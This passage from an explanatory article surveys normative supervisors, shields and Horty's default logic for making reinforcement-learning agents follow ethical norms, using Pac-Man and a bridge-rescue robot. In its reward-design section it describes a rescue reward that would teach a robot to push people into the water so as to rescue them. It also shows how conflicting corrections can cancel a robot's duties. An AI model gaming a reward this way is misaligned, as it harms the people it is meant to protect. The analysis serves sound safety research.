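| Hungry | vegan | 92% | 1,211.7 | 0.00 / 0.00 |
| Hungry | vegetarian | 94% | 1,413.8 | 0.01 / 0.79 |
| Hungry | vegetarian, plus a rule to avoid danger spots | 87% | 1,336.2 | 0.00 / 0.88 |

The hungry policy is the best test of the supervisor, because it had learned to eat ghosts, which the vegan norms forbid. With those norms enforced, the number of ghosts it ate fell from 1.7 per game to zero. Its average score fell by about 292 points, less than the 340 those ghosts had been worth, so the supervisor doesn't seem to have harmed the rest of its play. The rise in wins from 87 to 92 could easily be chance.

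The few violations in other conditions came from situations with no way out, such as when two edible ghosts trap Pac-Man from both sides. A violation can also occur when Pac-Man eats a power pellet at the same moment as it runs into the blue ghost, because the ghost wasn't edible when Pac-Man chose the move and the norm didn't apply yet. Something similar could happen on the bridge if a person stepped onto a square just as the robot did.

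The supervisor records each violation together with the state of the game. From these reports, Neufeld and colleagues identified four places in the maze where the vegetarian player might be unable to comply, and added a norm against entering them when a ghost was near. The player then ate no blue ghosts. Wins fell from 94 to 87 and the average score fell by 78 points, although 100 games are too few to be sure that the new norm reduced performance. The researchers did not have to retrain the policy, but they did have to read the reports and write the new norm themselves, because a filter that checks only the next move will let an agent enter a position where every available move breaks a rule.

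For the 2022 paper, Neufeld and colleagues trained the agent for 250 games, tested it in batches of 1,000 and tried eight norm bases. Two of these made it harder to win, and others added permissions. One contained a contrary-to-duty obligation, which applies only after the agent has violated another norm. In the bridge dilemma, an example would be "If you have pushed someone in, pull them out." The researchers argue that linear temporal logic, in which engineers usually write shields, cannot properly express such duties. It describes sequences of events with words like "always", "eventually" and "until", but has no symbol for obligation.

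### Switching between policies

The ban on eating ghosts came from the program by Noothigattu and colleagues (2019) that switches between a policy for scoring points and one learned from demonstrations. This design, called policy orchestration, has no written norms, and its switching component is also learned.

Neufeld and colleagues report that the unconstrained baseline of that earlier work averaged 1,675.9 points in the same maze. The orchestrated program averaged 1,268.5 points and ate 0.03 ghosts per game. Under the supervisor, the safe policy ate the same number of ghosts and scored slightly lower, while the hungry policy ate none. A difference of three ghosts in a hundred games is too small to show that either method is better.

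The two approaches differ more in what people can do with them. Policy orchestration can learn a norm that nobody has written down, provided that somebody can demonstrate it. However, Neufeld and colleagues object that its ethical reasoning remains partly implicit, that it doesn't justify its choices, and that it is unclear how transparent it would be with more complicated norms. To turn a vegan player into a vegetarian one, the designers would presumably need new demonstrations and more training, whereas the supervisor needed only a change to the norm base. On the other hand, a selector that switches to a different policy could make the bridge robot leave its delivery and go to a drowning person, whereas a filter can only remove moves from those available to the delivery policy.

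### From filtering moves to changing policies

Later work has mostly brought norms closer to the learning process. In *On Normative Reinforcement Learning via Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Neufeld, Bartocci and Ciabattoni called the effective and efficient integration of defeasible deontic logics into learning agents an open problem. Neufeld (2022), in *Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance*, attempted this by using the supervisor during training. The theorem prover determined when to punish the agent, and multi-objective reinforcement learning balanced avoiding violations against doing the agent's job. She reports that this was effective regardless of the size of the punishment. If that holds beyond her tests, designers would not need to tune that size.

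Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan (2024), in *Norm Compliance in Reinforcement Learning Agents via Restraining Bolts*, adapted another technique from safe reinforcement learning so that the agent minimises penalties for violating norms. Their case studies cover contrary-to-duty obligations, exceptions and obligations that extend over time. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas (2024), in *Formal Ethical Obligations in Reinforcement Learning Agents*, developed an algorithm that checks whether an agent has the right obligations and another that modifies its policy to meet them. They illustrate both partly on small grid worlds. They argue that working with logic makes trade-offs more transparent than working with rewards.

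*Deontically Constrained Policy Improvement in Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2025) also places norms on an agent that maximises utility, but it does not yet handle conflicts between norms, so it does not help with the hard case on the bridge. *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (2026) continues the work on combining norms with learning by proposing an end-to-end pipeline.

### Duties that a filter cannot enforce

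For the ban on pushing, checking one move at a time is enough. A push happens only when the robot steps onto an occupied bridge square, so a robot that never takes such a step never pushes anyone. "The robot never pushes anyone" is a safety property, which means roughly that something bad never happens. Formally, let $\sigma$ be an infinite run of the simulation, $\sigma_i$ its first $i$ states, and $P$ the set of runs that have the property. Then $P$ is a safety property if

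$$\sigma \notin P \;\Rightarrow\; \exists i\; \forall \beta:\; \sigma_i\beta \notin P ,$$

where $\beta$ stands for any continuation. In words, every violation happens at some definite point, after which nothing can undo it. A shield works by keeping the run from reaching that point.

Dargasz describes a variant of the bridge world in which people who fall in cannot climb out but never drown. The robot ought to pull them out eventually. This is a liveness property, which means that something good happens sooner or later:

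$$\forall \alpha\; \exists \beta:\; \alpha\beta \in P .$$

Every finite history $\alpha$ has some continuation that fulfils the duty. Even after ignoring a person for a thousand steps, the robot can still turn back and help. No single move breaks the duty, so a shield has nothing to block, and the robot could put off the rescue forever. Designers could turn the duty into a safety property by setting a deadline of, say, fifty steps, but they would have to justify the number, and the robot could still take all fifty steps.

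In the ordinary bridge world, where the robot must reach the person before they drown, a filter is poorly suited to enforcing "nobody ever drowns", even though this is formally a safety property. Suppose the rescue takes six moves and the person can survive for nine. A shield that looks only one move ahead would detect the danger too late to help. One that looks far enough ahead would let the robot spend three moves on its delivery and then block everything except the route to the person. It would need that route to decide what to block, so it would be doing the work of a rescue policy. The person would also spend three moves longer in the water than necessary, because the rule only requires the robot to prevent drowning, not to reach them as quickly as possible.

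Dargasz explains the difference by asking what would happen if the robot were not there. It would not push anyone, but people might still drown. The robot only has to refrain from certain moves to obey the ban, but it has to find and carry out a plan to prevent a drowning. She therefore thinks rescue is more accurately described as a change of task than as a constraint on the delivery.

She criticises the normative supervisor for reducing machine ethics to the enforcement of constraints. This is a little unfair, because the supervisor's logic can make a move obligatory as well as forbid one. The difficulty is that someone would have to write constitutive norms specifying which move counts as rescuing for every position of the robot and the people, which amounts to planning every route by hand. The 2024 design by Baum and colleagues has the same gap. Their shield permits only moves that begin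 a suitable course of action, such as a rescue, but they assumed that these moves were known in advance for every state and left having the agent learn them to future work.

Constraints can also leave the robot with no permissible action. In one formal model that Dargasz considers, each push counts as 1 toward one total, each drowning counts as 1 toward another, and each total has an upper limit. With both limits at 0, every action may be impermissible in the hard case, since moving forward pushes one person and anything else lets the other drown. She suggests setting the limit at 0 for pushes and 1 for drownings, to prioritize avoiding direct harm. But the robot would then be allowed one drowning even when the rules don't conflict, so it could carry its package past a person in the water when the bridge is empty. The superiority relation in the supervisor's logic avoids this problem because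 it applies only when two rules conflict.

### Do fixed rules presuppose deontology?

Dargasz's claim that fixed rules tie a machine to deontology is appealing partly because "deontic" sounds like "deontology". A deontic logic only expresses obligations and permissions, which every moral theory deals with. Utilitarians also believe that some actions are obligatory, and they can put these obligations in a norm base. Someone who favours whatever rules would have the best consequences if everyone followed them might well write down both rules of the bridge world.

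Neufeld and colleagues also leave the content of the norms open. People can replace ethical norms with legal or social ones, which they think differ in how they arise but not in what follows from them. Some deontic logics even have a utilitarian basis. *Deontically Constrained Policy Improvement in Reinforcement Learning Agents* starts from one called Expected Act Utilitarianism, designed for agents that act under uncertainty.

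This reply works less well for people who judge each action by its own likely results, because whether they would allow a push depends on the risks in the particular case. A norm base could include a rule for cases in which waiting would probably be fatal, but the robot would then need a label to identify those cases. Most of the moral calculation would go into producing the label rather than applying the rule.

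The objection also applies to Dargasz's own robot, which derives its duties from ranked rules with exceptions, and she acknowledges the technical similarity. Her more serious complaint is that designers of a normative supervisor must write a complete and correct set of rules in advance. They can also add rules later, as the vegetarian player shows, but an engineer has to study the violations and edit the norm base. Baum and colleagues wanted the agent to learn both its rules and their ranking from corrections in particular cases.

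## Deriving duties from ranked reasons and learning the ranking

A robot that learns its rules from corrections has to act long before it knows all of them, so it needs a logic that can derive a duty from whatever rules and rankings it has at the time. Baum and colleagues took this logic from the philosopher John Horty. His book *Reasons as Defaults* (2012) builds on default logic, the logic of rules that allow exceptions, to explain how reasons interact to support an action or a conclusion.

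### Default logic

In the lecture slides *Developing Default Logic as a Theory of Reasons*, Horty describes default rules, which hold unless a higher-ranked rule defeats them. For example, birds normally fly, so if you learn that Tweety is a bird, you may conclude that it flies. But penguins normally don't fly, and this rule ranks higher, so if you then learn that Tweety is a penguin, you should withdraw the conclusion. Horty defines a reason as the premise of a rule that currently applies, so an outweighed reason still counts as a reason.

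A default theory has three parts, $\langle W, \Delta, <\rangle$. $W$ contains the facts, $\Delta$ the default rules, and $\delta < \delta'$ means that rule $\delta'$ has priority over rule $\delta$. The ranking may leave some pairs of rules unranked. The bridge world needs two rules,

$$\delta_B : B \to \text{spare}, \qquad \delta_D : D \to \text{rescue}.$$

Here $B$ labels a person on the bridge, $D$ labels a person drowning, and "spare" means not pushing anyone off. A reason theory is the pair $\langle \Delta, <\rangle$. It excludes the facts, which change from state to state.

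The agent has to decide which rules to follow. Horty calls any set of rules $S$ that it might adopt a scenario, and he classifies the rules relative to that scenario. With $\text{Prem}$ for a rule's premise, $\text{Conc}$ for its conclusion and $\vdash$ for "logically implies", the definitions are

$$\begin{aligned}
\text{Triggered}(S) &= \{\delta \in \Delta : W \cup \text{Conc}(S) \vdash \text{Prem}(\delta)\}\\
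\text{Conflicted}(S) &= \{\delta \in \Delta : W \cup \text{Conc}(S) \vdash \neg\text{Conc}(\delta)\}\\
\text{Defeated}(S) &= \{\delta \in \Delta : \exists\,\delta' \in \text{Triggered}(S) \text{ with } \delta < \delta' \text{ and } W \cup \{\text{Conc}(\delta')\} \vdash \neg\text{Conc}(\delta)\}.
\end{aligned}$$

So a rule is triggered if its premise follows from the facts and the conclusions the agent has already accepted. It is conflicted if the same facts and conclusions rule out what it recommends. It is defeated if a triggered rule of higher rank recommends something incompatible. The binding rules are those that are triggered and neither conflicted nor defeated. A scenario is proper if

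$$S = \text{Binding}(S),$$

which means that an agent that adopts these rules is bound by all of them and by no others.

Horty adds a condition because a rule such as "if $A$, then $A$" could pass this test by supplying its own premise. The bridge rules can't do that, since their premises are labels and their conclusions are duties. For the same reason, the agent always has at least one proper scenario, whereas some default theories have none.

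### Four states on the bridge

The agent must first check whether its duties conflict. Baum and colleagues link each duty to the set of actions that could begin to fulfil it. Suppose the robot is directly above the bridge and a person is on the first bridge square. The duty to spare that person permits five of the six actions, all except moving down. If someone is drowning beyond the bridge, the duty to rescue permits only moving down. The two sets have no action in common, so the agent adds $\neg(\text{spare} \wedge \text{rescue})$ to its facts. If the person is instead drowning just off the northern shore to the left, the duty to rescue permits only moving left. The duty to spare also permits moving left, so the duties do not conflict.

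Three of the four states are easy. With only a person on the bridge, $W = \{B\}$ triggers the bridge rule alone, and the proper scenario is $\{\delta_B\}$. With only a person drowning, it is $\{\delta_D\}$. When both are present but the rules don't conflict, it is $\{\delta_B, \delta_D\}$, whether or not the rules are ranked. Even an agent that ranks rescue first will not push anyone in this state, because a higher-ranked rule defeats a lower one only if their conclusions conflict.

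In the hard case, $W = \{B, D, \neg(\text{spare} \wedge \text{rescue})\}$, and the agent has four scenarios to test:

| Scenario | Binding rules without a ranking | Binding rules with rescue ranked higher |
|---|---|---|
| No rules | both | rescue rule |
| Bridge rule | bridge rule (proper) | none |
| Rescue rule | rescue rule (proper) | rescue rule (proper) |
| Both rules | none | none |

Suppose the agent ranks rescue higher and tries adopting only the bridge rule. Accepting "spare" rules out "rescue", so the rescue rule is conflicted. But the rescue rule is still triggered because a person is drowning, and it defeats the bridge rule because it ranks higher. No rule is binding, so the scenario is not proper. Without a ranking, nothing defeats the bridge rule and the scenario is proper. If the agent adopts both rules, their conclusions contradict the facts. A contradiction implies everything,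 including the negation of each duty, so both rules are conflicted.

The wording of the bridge rule affects how often such conflicts occur. If the person is on the second bridge square, the 2024 rule requires the robot to wait, but Dargasz's rule allows it to step onto the first square. Her robot can therefore walk onto the bridge to reach a drowning person and face the conflict one move later.

### Choosing when nothing is ranked

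Without a ranking, the hard case has two proper scenarios, and Horty considers three ways to deal with this. The agent can pick one scenario arbitrarily, which he calls sensible. It can accept every duty that appears in at least one scenario, but then the robot ought both to spare and to rescue, and will fail in one duty whatever it does. Or it can accept only what follows from every scenario, which in the hard case is the weaker duty "spare or rescue", and either choice fulfils it.

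Baum and colleagues combine the first and third answers. The robot picks a proper scenario at random, which fulfils the weaker duty. Dargasz compares the alternative to Buridan's ass, the donkey that starves between two equally tempting piles of hay in a philosophical paradox.

The random choice gives the two duties unequal chances because the algorithm repeats it at every step. Suppose the robot waits whenever it picks the bridge rule, and the person needs three more steps to leave the bridge. To avoid a push, the robot has to pick the bridge rule three times in a row, which has a chance of $0.5^3$, or one in eight. The chances would be equal if the robot chose once and kept to its choice until the conflict was over.

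### Constraints filter moves and goals take control

The 2024 design uses a filter for every duty. Dargasz divides the duties into moral constraints, such as not pushing, and moral goals, such as rescuing. A constraint usually leaves the robot several permissible moves. She argues that the robot should pursue a goal as well as it can, since a quick rescue is better than a slow one. Fulfilling a goal is therefore an optimisation task, and reinforcement learning can train a separate policy for it. The reward can be 1 for each goal, because the ranking already settles the trade-offs between duties.

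Let $S^*$ be the proper scenario that the robot has picked. If it contains a goal, the policy for that goal takes control. If it contains only constraints, the delivery policy stays in charge but may choose only from the moves

$$\bigcap_{\delta \in S^*} \text{safe}^{\,\text{Conc}(\delta)}(s),$$

where $\text{safe}^{\varphi}(s)$ is the set of moves in state $s$ that are sufficiently unlikely to violate constraint $\varphi$.

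Dargasz proves that the rescue policy, even without a filter, can't push someone while the bridge rule is also binding. The policy picks exactly one move, and the agent counts only that move as rescuing. If the move broke another duty in $S^*$, no move would comply with both duties, and the agent would already have added this conflict to its facts. Both rules would then be conflicted, so $S^*$ would differ from its own binding rules and would not be proper. This contradicts the assumption that the agent picked a proper scenario.

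The proof concerns duties as the trained networks define them, so if a badly trained rescue policy moves the robot away from the drowning person, that move counts as rescuing. Counting only one move as rescuing can also create unnecessary conflicts. If two first moves are equally good for the rescue but one would push somebody, the robot has a conflict when its policy happens to select the move that pushes. The 2024 definition avoids this by allowing several moves to count as rescuing.

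Three constraints can conflict even when no two of them do. For example, if they permit {left, right}, {right, up} and {left, up}, each pair shares a move, but no move satisfies all three. Baum and colleagues therefore check every group of triggered rules for conflicts, not just pairs.

### Learning from a moral judge

The agent starts with no rules and no ranking. It learns from a moral judge, a person or program that tells the agent which duty it broke and for what reason. Formally, the judge is a partial function,

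$$\text{MoralJudge}(s, l(s), a) = (\varphi, X),$$

where $s$ is the state, $l(s)$ its labels, $a$ the action the agent took, $\varphi$ the duty it should have followed and $X$ the label that is the reason for that duty. The function is undefined when the judge has no complaint. At every time step the agent does the following:

1. It reads the labels, works out which of its duties conflict and puts both into $W$.
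2. It computes the proper scenarios and picks one of them, $S^*$, at random.
3. It acts, either by following the policy for a moral goal or by following its delivery policy within the constraints.
4. If the judge reports $(\varphi, X)$, it forms the rule $\delta_{\text{new}} : X \to \varphi$ and adds it to $\Delta$ unless it already has that rule.
5. It ranks $\delta_{\text{new}}$ above every rule in $S^*$ and adds all rankings that follow by transitivity.

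The last step changes the ranking to

$$\big(< \cup\, \{\delta < \delta_{\text{new}} : \delta \in S^*\}\big)^{+},$$

where the plus sign stands for the rankings added by transitivity. Dargasz introduced this addition, which the 2024 algorithm does not contain.

Two corrections can be enough to teach the agent everything it needs on the bridge. Suppose the judge ranks rescue first. In the first situation, the agent is above the bridge, someone is on the first square and nobody is in the water. The agent has no rules, so its only proper scenario is the empty set. It moves down and the person falls in. The judge reports (spare, $B$), and the agent adds the bridge rule but no ranking, because it followed no rules when it acted.

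The second situation is the hard case. The agent has only the bridge rule, so it detects no conflict. Its proper scenario is $\{\delta_B\}$, the filter removes "down", and the robot waits. The judge reports (rescue, $D$). The agent adds the rescue rule and ranks it above the bridge rule. When the hard case comes up again, the agent follows the rescue rule and moves down, and the judge does not object.

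The order of the lessons matters. If the agent learns each rule in a state with only one label, it ends up with both rules and no ranking. It then needs a third correction, which it can get only after meeting the hard case and randomly choosing to wait. If the agent meets the hard case before it has any rules, its delivery policy moves it down, which is also the first step of the rescue. The judge evaluates only the action, so it doesn't complain, even though the agent had no reason for taking it.

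Baum and colleagues chose this kind of feedback because people naturally tell each other what they did wrong and why. In Dargasz's experiments, the judge was a program with a hard-coded reason theory and rules for the moves each duty requires. Her agent ignores complaints about a duty it already recognised as binding. The judge may object to how the agent carried out a duty, for example to which of two drowning people it went to first, and without this exception step 5 would then rank the rescue rule above itself.

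A coded judge is useful for testing the learning mechanism, but someone has to write down the finished theory first. Dargasz acknowledges that this conflicts with the idea that designers shouldn't need the right moral rules in advance, and she envisages a human or group of humans as the judge.

### Building norms case by case

Baum and colleagues say that a 2022 paper by Ilaria Canavotto and Horty inspired their method of learning from individual cases. Canavotto's announcement of a seminar talk on this work, *Piecemeal knowledge acquisition for computational normative reasoning* (2023), describes a hybrid approach to acquiring and representing knowledge for machine ethics. She also spoke on machine ethics and precedent-based reasoning at a seminar at Dagstuhl, a German centre for computer science. Ciabattoni, Horty and colleagues introduced the seminar's report.

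Like a common-law court, the robot's judge decides one case at a time and states a reason, which the agent applies to later cases. In common law, later courts learn from a decision that the stated reasons outweighed those on the losing side, and courts bound by the precedent have to respect that ranking. They can still decide differently if the new case has a relevant feature that the old one lacked. A body of law can grow this way without anybody writing a complete code at the start.

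But a precedent ranks the winning reason above only the reasons that opposed it, and a court bound by an earlier decision may not simply add a contradictory one. Step 5 of the robot's algorithm ranks the new rule above every rule the agent had followed, even those that did not oppose it, and never checks whether the new ranking contradicts an old one.

### How corrections corrupt the ranking

The first omission can cause trouble even with only two rules. Suppose the judge thinks the robot should never push anyone, even to save a life, and has already taught it the bridge rule. Now one person is on the bridge and another is drowning off the northern shore, just to the robot's left. The robot could pull the drowning person out without touching the one on the bridge, but it doesn't know the rescue rule, so it waits for the bridge to clear. The judge correctly reports (rescue, $D$). The agent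 adds the rescue rule and, because it had been following the bridge rule, ranks the rescue rule above it.

The two duties did not conflict in that situation, and the judge never said which was more important. But when the agent next meets the hard case, it will push the person off the bridge. The judge will then report (spare, $B$), and the agent will rank the bridge rule above the rescue rule. Since the algorithm never removes rankings, each rule will then rank above the other.

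Such a cycle removes both duties in the hard case. Each rule defeats the other, so neither is binding and the only proper scenario is the empty set. The robot then follows its delivery policy and pushes the person to get the package to the other side. Further complaints do not help, because the agent now follows no rules in the hard case and step 5 has nothing to rank the judge's rule above. The rules still work when they don't conflict, which could make the fault hard to notice.

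Baum and colleagues expected that human feedback might be inconsistent, left that problem to future research, and planned to start with a program that gives only consistent feedback. The example shows that consistent feedback is not enough, since its judge never contradicts itself. The coded judge in Dargasz's experiments ranked rescue first, so an accidental ranking of rescue above the bridge rule would have matched the judge's own ranking. A simple fix would be to rank the new rule above only those rules it conflicts with in the current state.

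This repair doesn't help if two judges really disagree. Suppose one judge has taught the agent to put rescue first. The other sees it push somebody and reports (spare, $B$). The agent followed only the rescue rule, which conflicted with the bridge rule, so it adds the opposite ranking and creates the same cycle. The agent could delete the old ranking instead, but then it would obey whichever judge had corrected it last.

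Dargasz suggests that research on voting and public deliberation could help determine who should judge. Voting on the rankings can produce a cycle. Suppose three judges rank three duties as $a > b > c$, $b > c > a$ and $c > a > b$. Each judge is consistent, but different majorities put $a$ above $b$, $b$ above $c$, and $c$ above $a$. The transitivity step then ranks every duty above every other, so any two that conflict cancel each other out.

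Dargasz also thinks that not just anyone should have the authority to shape the robot's reasons. She worries that relying on public opinion could commit the designers to ethical relativism without their noticing. She proposes involving ethicists and starting the agent with some reasons that many moral theories support. Giving the agent initial reasons also has a practical advantage, because an agent with an empty theory learns about a duty only after breaking it. In the bridge dilemma, it would learn the rule only after someone had ended up in the water.

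### The case against a fixed ranking

Even a ranking without cycles may be too rigid. The label "a person is drowning" omits how long the person can hold out, and "a person is on the bridge" omits how many people are there. An agent that ranks rescue first will therefore push whenever the two rules conflict, regardless of how much the push would help.

Suppose a person in the water has a 30 per cent chance of drowning at each step (a value Dargasz used in one of her tests) and must survive six steps until the robot arrives. If the robot hurries, the chance of survival is $0.7^6 \approx 11.8$ per cent. If it waits one step for the bridge to clear, the chance is $0.7^7 \approx 8.2$ per cent. Hurrying gains about 3.5 percentage points, but the robot may have to throw a second person into the same water. The agent treats this case the same as one in which the person can hold out for exactly six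 steps, where waiting would be fatal, and one in which they can hold out for twenty, where waiting would not affect their survival.

Dargasz compares this with the charge that deontology is fanatical because people who never break a moral rule may allow a catastrophe. She considers the rescue-first ranking plausible, assuming the judge doesn't know how long the person can survive or how likely a collision is to push someone. This is a reasonable defence of the ranking as a rule for acting without that information, but it doesn't explain why a robot with better information should ignore it.

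She also sees an advantage in the rigidity. A reward-based agent might suddenly change its behaviour when the chance of drowning rises from 10 to 11 per cent, at a threshold nobody chose. A fixed ranking prevents such jumps, but it also prevents the agent from responding to a rise from 10 to 90 per cent, which most people would consider morally important.

### Rankings that depend on reasons

Horty's logic includes a remedy, which Dargasz discusses as future work. In a variable priority default theory, the ranking is itself a conclusion of default rules. Let $T$ mean that the robot can spare the person on the bridge and still have good enough prospects of a rescue:

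$$T:\quad \exists\, a \in \text{safe}^{\,\text{spare}}(s):\; \mathbb{E}\big[G_{\text{rescue}} \mid s, a\big] > \tau .$$

Here $G_{\text{rescue}}$ is the return for the rescue if the robot first takes action $a$ and then follows its rescue policy, and $\tau$ is a threshold. Two additional rules set the ranking. Dargasz's formulas have the two orders the wrong way round compared with her explanation of them. With that corrected, they are

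$$\delta_3 : T \to (\delta_D \prec \delta_B), \qquad \delta_4 : \neg T \to (\delta_B \prec \delta_D),$$

where $\prec$ is a symbol within the rules for "has lower priority than".

A scenario now generates its own ranking, and it is proper if it contains exactly the rules that are binding under that ranking. When there is still time in the hard case, the agent could adopt $\{\delta_B, \delta_3\}$. Then $\delta_3$ ranks the bridge rule above the rescue rule, so the bridge rule defeats the rescue rule. Exactly $\delta_B$ and $\delta_3$ are binding, which makes the scenario proper. If the agent instead adopts $\{\delta_D, \delta_3\}$, $\delta_D$ is defeated under the ranking from $\delta_3$, so the scenario is not proper. The robot therefore waits. If there is no time, $\delta_4$ gives the opposite ranking and the robot pushes.

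Dargasz also considers another solution, which is to count any move with a return above the threshold as fulfilling the duty to rescue. Waiting one step would then count as rescuing, so there would be no conflict. She points out that the resulting explanation could mislead people, because the robot's list of binding duties would include the rescue while onlookers saw it standing still. With variable priorities, the threshold is part of a rule's premise, and the robot's reasons include the fact that there was still time.

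Choosing $\tau$ is a moral decision, though it looks like a technical one, and Dargasz argues that the programmer shouldn't make it alone. Applying $\tau$ to expected return is also questionable, because expected return combines the chance of a rescue with how soon it happens. With a discount factor of 0.9 and a reward of 1, a rescue that is certain to succeed on move 12 has an expected return of $0.9^{11} \approx 0.31$. A rescue on move 2 with only a 35 per cent chance of success has almost the same expected return, $0.35 \times 0.9 \approx 0.32$. If these are the expected returns after waiting and $\tau$ is 0.5, the robot pushes in both cases, although in the first it could have waited and still saved the person. A threshold on the probability of arriving in time would distinguish the two cases.

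Variable priorities could also help when judges disagree. Horty's example is Richard Nixon, who was a Quaker and a Republican. Under one default rule, Quakers are pacifists, and under another, Republicans are not. If the Quaker rule ranks higher, the theory supports only the conclusion that Nixon was a pacifist, according to the review of *Reasons as Defaults* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews. Horty then adds two rules that rank the first two in opposite orders, and a fifth that decides between those added rules. On the bridge, the agent could store each judge's ranking as a separate rule and use another rule to decide whose takes priority. Without that last rule, it would again have to choose at random, but it would follow one of the judges instead of losing both duties.

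Some reasons switch off other reasons, and a ranking can't express this. If an object looks red but you have taken a drug that makes everything look red, you can't rely on how the object looks, though the drug is no evidence that it has another colour. Horty represents this with a conclusion $\text{Out}(\delta)$, which stops the rule $\delta$ from being triggered. A robot could use it to switch off its rescue rule while engineers test the drowning alarm. Moving the rescue rule to the bottom of the ranking wouldn't do this, because the rule would still be binding whenever nothing opposed it. In an earlier article, also called *Reasons as Defaults*, Horty applied these tools to Jonathan Dancy's argument for an extreme form of particularism. The argument starts from the claim that a fact can be a reason in one context but not in another.

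The algorithm for learning from the judge covers none of these extensions. When the judge reports (rescue, $D$), the agent can't determine whether rescue should take priority always or only when time is short. Dargasz wants the judge to teach the thresholds too, but doesn't specify the form of that feedback.

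## Training the learned parts and joining them to the rules

The robot can derive from its reason theory that it must rescue someone, but the theory doesn't specify which way to walk. Baum and colleagues had assumed that somebody would supply the moves that begin to fulfil each duty in every state. Dargasz instead trained neural networks to supply these moves. Her robot has a delivery network, a rescue network and a guard network. The guard network predicts which action would push someone off the bridge, so that the shield can block that action.

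### What each network learns

The delivery and rescue networks use deep Q-learning. Ordinary Q-learning, which Ecoffet and Lehman also tried in their voting agents, keeps a table with an estimate $Q(s,a)$ for each state $s$ and action $a$ and corrects it after every move:

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha\,\big[\,r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)\,\big],$$

where $r$ is the reward, $s'$ the new state and $\alpha$ the learning rate. Deep Q-learning replaces the table with a neural network, which can also produce estimates for states it never met in training.

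This kind of training is unstable because successive moves resemble each other and because the network helps produce the targets it is trained to match. Dargasz used the two standard remedies. Her program stored 1,000 past moves and trained on random batches of 32, and it computed the targets with a second copy of the network, updated only every 1,000 steps.

The guard is a contextual bandit, a simpler learner that sees a situation, picks one action, receives a reward and starts again with a new situation. It doesn't account for later consequences, so it needs no discount factor. Dargasz trained it as an adversary, rewarding it for pushing people off the bridge. The robot then uses what the guard has learned in order to avoid those actions.

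| | Delivery network | Rescue network | Guard network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward | 1 for reaching the goal | 1 when the last person in the water is out | 1 for pushing someone in |
| Method | deep Q-learning | deep Q-learning | contextual bandit |
| Episode ends | on delivery | when everyone is out | after one move |
| Training on the first map | 3,000 episodes | 3,000 episodes | 30,000 resets |
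| Discount factor | 0.9 | 0.9 | none |

All three used a learning rate of 0.001. The program placed the robot and the people at random before each episode and stopped any episode after 100 steps. The networks' inputs included everyone's position but not how long anyone had been in the water. On the first map, people drown after 15 steps.

Dargasz trained the rescue network first, then the delivery network, then the guard. The robot then learned its rules in 100 episodes of feedback from the moral judge. She points out that this order does not fit well with the idea behind the robot, because whoever builds the networks in advance must already know which duties the judge will teach and whether each is a goal or a constraint. She would prefer a system in which the robot responds to a new correction by classifying the duty, adding a suitable network and training it alongside the others.

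### Why the rescue reward waits for the last person

Dargasz rewarded the robot for empty water rather than for each rescue, because rewarding rescues would probably teach it to push people in so that it could pull them out again.

Suppose someone is in the water and the robot can rescue them on move 8. With a reward for each rescue, this earns $0.9^7 \approx 0.48$. If the robot instead knocks a bystander in on move 1, pulls them out on move 2 and rescues the first person on move 9, it earns $0.9 + 0.9^8 \approx 1.33$. Under Dargasz's scheme, the extra victim only delays the reward, reducing it from 0.48 to 0.43.

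Under her version, when nobody is in the water, the quickest way to earn the reward may still be to push someone in and pull them out. The rules prevent this, because the rescue network takes control only when someone is already drowning. Taken literally, her formula would also reward the agent when the last person drowns, since the simulator then moves them off the map. This shows how easily a reward can differ from the duty it stands for, although her test scores suggest that the program itself doesn't make this mistake.

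### How the guard blocks a move

The robot ranks its six actions by their value for the delivery, and the shield carries out the highest-ranked action that the guard does not score above 0.8. Dargasz lists the guard's scores for states on the first map where the robot is next to someone on the bridge. When the person was directly below, moving down typically scored above 0.99 and the other actions close to 0.

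The threshold of 0.8 is a little high. The lowest score for a harmful move in her list is about 0.81, so a slightly worse guard would have allowed that push. No harmless action in those states scored as high as 0.07, so a threshold of 0.5 would have blocked the same moves there with more room for error.

The threshold also depends on how dangerous a collision is. A contextual bandit learns the average reward for an action, and on the first map every collision knocks the person in, so the average is 1. If Dargasz had trained the guard on a bridge where only half the collisions knocked the person in, the scores for pushing would have settled near 0.5, and a threshold of 0.8 would have blocked nothing. Choosing the threshold is therefore partly a moral decision about how much risk the robot may impose on the people it meets.

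Dargasz calls the guard highly prototypical because it relies on two assumptions. One is that at most one action in any state could push somebody. An adversary needs only one such action to earn its reward, so training does little to teach it about a second. The assumption fails if the robot is on the bridge with one person in front and one behind, although this could not happen on any of her maps.

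The other assumption is that the robot does not need to look ahead. Each of the guard's training episodes ends after one move, so moving right up to a person without touching them counts as harmless. This is a reasonable reading of "do not push", but it gives designers no way to make the robot keep its distance.

A safety critic, a tool from safe reinforcement learning, would remove both assumptions. It is a network that estimates how likely and how serious later violations are if the robot takes a given action. It usually trains alongside the policy, on the same moves. The designers would still have to choose a threshold for it.

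### The blocked bridge

Dargasz trained the guard last, so there was no shield while the delivery network was learning. This did little harm on the first map, because the person on the bridge keeps walking and the way soon clears. To see what happens when the way stays blocked, she used a map with two bridges and placed a person permanently on the left one, which lies on the shortest route to the goal.

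She trained one robot without the shield and then tested it with the shield on. In 1,000 episodes from the fixed start in the upper left, it pushed nobody and made no deliveries. It kept trying to enter the left bridge, and the shield kept stopping it. She then trained a robot with the shield on from the beginning. It learned to take the right bridge, made 1,000 deliveries in 1,000 episodes and again pushed nobody.

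The arithmetic shows why. By the coordinates Dargasz gives, a robot directly above the blocked square is 4 moves from its goal if it goes straight ahead and 12 if it uses the other bridge. A perfectly trained delivery network would assign these values:

| Action | Trained without the shield | Trained with the shield |
|---|---|---|
| Move down onto the left bridge | 0.729 | not available |
| Stand still | 0.656 | 0.282 |
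| Step towards the right bridge | 0.590 | 0.314 |

The values learned without the shield again show the illusion of control, because waiting looks good only if the bridge will be open at the next step. When the agent trains with the shield on, waiting only delays taking the long way round.

Dargasz concludes that the modular design can't keep the learning of deliveries separate from moral decisions when these involve constraints, although she had hoped it would. The robot has to respect a constraint while it delivers, so the best delivery route depends on the constraint. She notes that Neufeld and colleagues met the same difficulty with their normative supervisor. The difficulty also affects how the robot can take on new duties later. It can learn the rescue rule by adding a rescue network and leaving its other networks unchanged, but to learn the bridge rule it needs a guard and must then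 relearn its deliveries under the new shield.

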